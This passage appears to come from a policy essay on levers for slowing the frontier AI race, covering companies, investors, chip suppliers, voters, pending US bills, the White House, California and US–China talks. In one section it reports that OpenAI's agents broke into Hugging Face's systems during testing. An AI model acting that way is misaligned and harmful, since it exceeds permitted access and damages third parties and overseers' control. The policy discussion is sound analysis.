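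Persuading one or two executives may not be enough. In the example, a careful company gets 0.32 if its rival cuts corners, so its managers would be tempted to cut corners too. Zuckerberg objects to a slowdown, and nobody at Meta can outvote him. Smaller developers might also catch up during a long pause, though not during a short one.

Employees have more power than their job titles suggest, because a laboratory can't easily replace its best researchers. OpenAI's staff forced the board to take Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave, and a similar threat could delay a training run. But employees who made one would risk their jobs and shares. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, one of whom said they believed it was for "prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests. Researchers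 who resign in protest can attract attention, as one from Anthropic did in September by writing that AI could "kill us all in a decade", but they also leave the decisions to colleagues who worry less.

Many investors should in principle be easier to persuade than executives, because they own shares in several competitors. A pension fund that holds Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has little reason to care which of them wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, its *e* would be close to 0, and teams with *e* = 0 take every precaution. Yet funds seldom interfere in how companies develop products, and if they told competitors to slow down together, they could face antitrust action themselves. Investors have more influence when companies need new money. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI will need a great deal of it, and lenders could ask for safety conditions as they ask for other safeguards. Investors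 who fear a costly accident have a selfish reason to do so.

### Chip suppliers

A few suppliers could slow every developer at once. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits on them. Nvidia designs more AI chips than anyone else. All three earn more when developers build faster, so moral appeals are unlikely to persuade them. But governments already decide where these companies may sell, and could use the same powers to restrict how much any one developer buys.

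So far, US politicians have argued mostly about sales to China. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is about half the number of H100 equivalents OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, although the chips aren't all equivalent. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

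House leaders from both parties now support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban Chinese companies from buying the best chips or using them remotely. The ban would have mixed effects on the chances of a slowdown. It would make China less likely to win the race, so Washington could restrain its own companies at less risk, but it would also make Beijing more hostile and give it a stronger motive to catch up.

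### Voters and Congress

American voters seem to want slower progress. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites polls that an AI model looked up. In a February 2026 Pew poll, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. In an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would "destroy humanity" someday. Neither result shows how many people would accept a slowdown if they thought China would overtake the United States.

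In one exit poll from the November 2026 midterms, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined the two subjects, so someone angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as someone who feared superintelligence. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. These measures slow construction directly, whatever anyone thinks about AGI. If enough places do the same, developers could run short of sites and power, though they may build elsewhere.

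Democrats won both chambers and will hold the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44 when the new Congress meets in January. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were before the outgoing Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

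Proposals to slow the race differ in how much they would affect training, which determines the pace of the race more than releases do. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, from July, relies instead on emergency orders from the Department of Homeland Security.

| Proposal | What it would add | Would it slow training? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to outsiders, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | It could, but most measures would take 18 months to start |
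| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Not directly |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Audits and disclosure, but no binding federal safety standards | Mostly not |
| AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu and a Republican co-sponsor | Orders to slow or shut down a system after an incident | Not for models still in testing |

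Three of these four proposals began with support from both parties. In July Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Her changes to the bill would require companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models and to submit that work to audits. These requirements wouldn't slow recursive self-improvement, but officials need that information before they can limit it.

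Rep. Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but the bill appears not to cover that kind of incident. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in started during a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

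Lieu's bill would fine companies up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, for defying an emergency order. In the worked example, the penalty has to exceed 24% of the value of winning. If a company valued winning at $1 trillion, the penalty would have to exceed $240 billion to deter it. A regulator trying to slow a race with prizes that large would need the power to stop a training run, because the developer might treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

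President Trump could veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so even with every Democrat, supporters of a slowdown would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They therefore have to persuade either Trump or a substantial minority of his party. Some Republicans have already moved toward restrictions. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for the FRONTIER Act, said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

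In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a stronger bill that would permanently ban companies from developing superintelligence. The bill's summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance". That definition would also cover AGI, which probably makes the bill harder to pass.

### The White House

Trump has rejected a slowdown, but his officials have become more involved in what companies release. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, which sets a deadline for a promise in September's voluntary accord. Hashim and colleagues say that Schiff's licensing bill would in effect put the administration's current approach into law.

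The president has more options than anyone else on this list. He can sign or veto a law, use export controls within hours, as his officials did in June, and negotiate with Xi. He also believes that the United States is well ahead of China, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions without losing. One could therefore urge him to give up part of that lead to take precautions while still trying to win. This argument would fail if he thinks the lead exists only because nobody has slowed down.

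An accident could persuade the president more quickly than an argument. Alarm about Mythos led to the June executive order on voluntary tests of new models. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants to make such tests compulsory and give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

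### Courts and California

Judges can change how much AI companies pay for being careless, but they can't set the pace of development. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks. If companies expect to pay damages for accidents like that, those damages work like the penalty in the example. They would be too small to deter a company that thinks it is competing for control of the future, and no court can collect damages after the worst kind of catastrophe. Courts may also strike down rules that would slow development if the same companies challenge them.

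In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin writes that California's government may be the best one to lobby. Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended letting the state order the shutdown of a model in an emergency, having independent evaluators oversee every major developer, and capping the computing power a company may give to AI systems that do AI research. The cap is the most direct limit on recursive self-improvement that any government is considering. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

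Wiblin gives three reasons for starting in California. The president has no veto over state law, Congress is now unlikely to override it, and the companies couldn't move their researchers out of the state within a few months. He thinks full recursive self-improvement might become possible by next summer, in which case a federal law that takes 18 months to start would be too late. But Newsom has vetoed a safety bill before, these are still only recommendations, and Wiblin expects a challenge in court.

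### Beijing

American campaigners have little influence in Beijing, but American officials have some, and so do Chinese scientists and company founders. China's leaders could slow their own developers more easily than Trump could slow his, since they already hold back releases and decide which foreign chips companies may buy. It is less clear whether they would restrain development for safety. China is behind, so a freeze at current levels would favour the United States.

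Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

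Neither leader promised to train models more slowly. The talks are still useful because regular contact can change what a government believes about its rival, and in the worked example its decision depends on that belief. An official whose Chinese counterparts talk about factories and loss of control, and never about beating America to AGI, might lower *q*. The official might also suspect deception, so talks would be more persuasive if each side let the other check some of what it says.

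### Where to push first

Some people would try to persuade the companies first. A handful of executives could slow development immediately without a vote or a treaty, and they also influence politicians. The day after Amodei published his September essay, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that executives were warning of serious threats and that "we must heed their call". He introduced his licensing bill less than three months later. He had been hearing similar warnings for years, so the essay was not the only influence on him, but it probably made it easier for him to express alarm.

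The main objection is that voluntary restraint lasts only as long as the least willing competitor goes along with it. In the example, both companies would be better off if both were careful, but both cut corners anyway. Public pressure can penalize cutting corners, especially for a company like Anthropic that sells itself as the safe choice, but it would have to be strong and reach Meta and xAI too. Pressure on companies alone is therefore more likely to produce short delays than a lasting slowdown.

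Others would try to persuade the federal government first, because one regulator could bind every US developer. No company would then lose ground to an American rival by being careful, and none would need an antitrust waiver to obey the law. Leaders who say they can't slow down alone would also lose that excuse. This approach addresses the rivalry among American companies, the one the evidence shows most clearly.

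But it depends on a president who rejects a slowdown because of China. The example suggests that his position isn't irrational if he believes that there is more than a one-in-three chance that China is racing, that the danger from haste is modest, and that losing would be a disaster. Campaigners who talk only about safety don't address two of those three beliefs. They could also start by asking for less, such as a required delay of a few weeks before companies use a new model to build the next one. That would shrink the American lead only slightly, and would be easier to defend than a ban in a debate about China.

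A third group wants the American and Chinese governments to act together. Rendall and colleagues urge the United States to pursue cooperation alongside its own safety measures, and Katzke and Futerman think that rational states would keep an agreement not to build superintelligence if each could verify the other's compliance. They argue that verification wouldn't have to be perfect, because each side would gain so much from mutual restraint. An agreement would also directly address the objection about China.

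Inspectors who can see enough to confirm that a country is complying may also learn its secrets, which is one of the main reasons arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence because satellites can see the enormous data centres needed to build it. But as long as developers train models and serve customers in the same data centres, inspectors would also need access to the companies' records, which neither government has offered.

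The other danger of this approach is delay. If each government waits for the other to sign, companies can keep accelerating while diplomats talk, and officials who never wanted limits can support negotiations instead of imposing them. Even without a treaty, the US government can require audits, find out how much AI research its companies have handed over to AI, and build the means of stopping a training run. It would need all three to keep its side of any later agreement with China.
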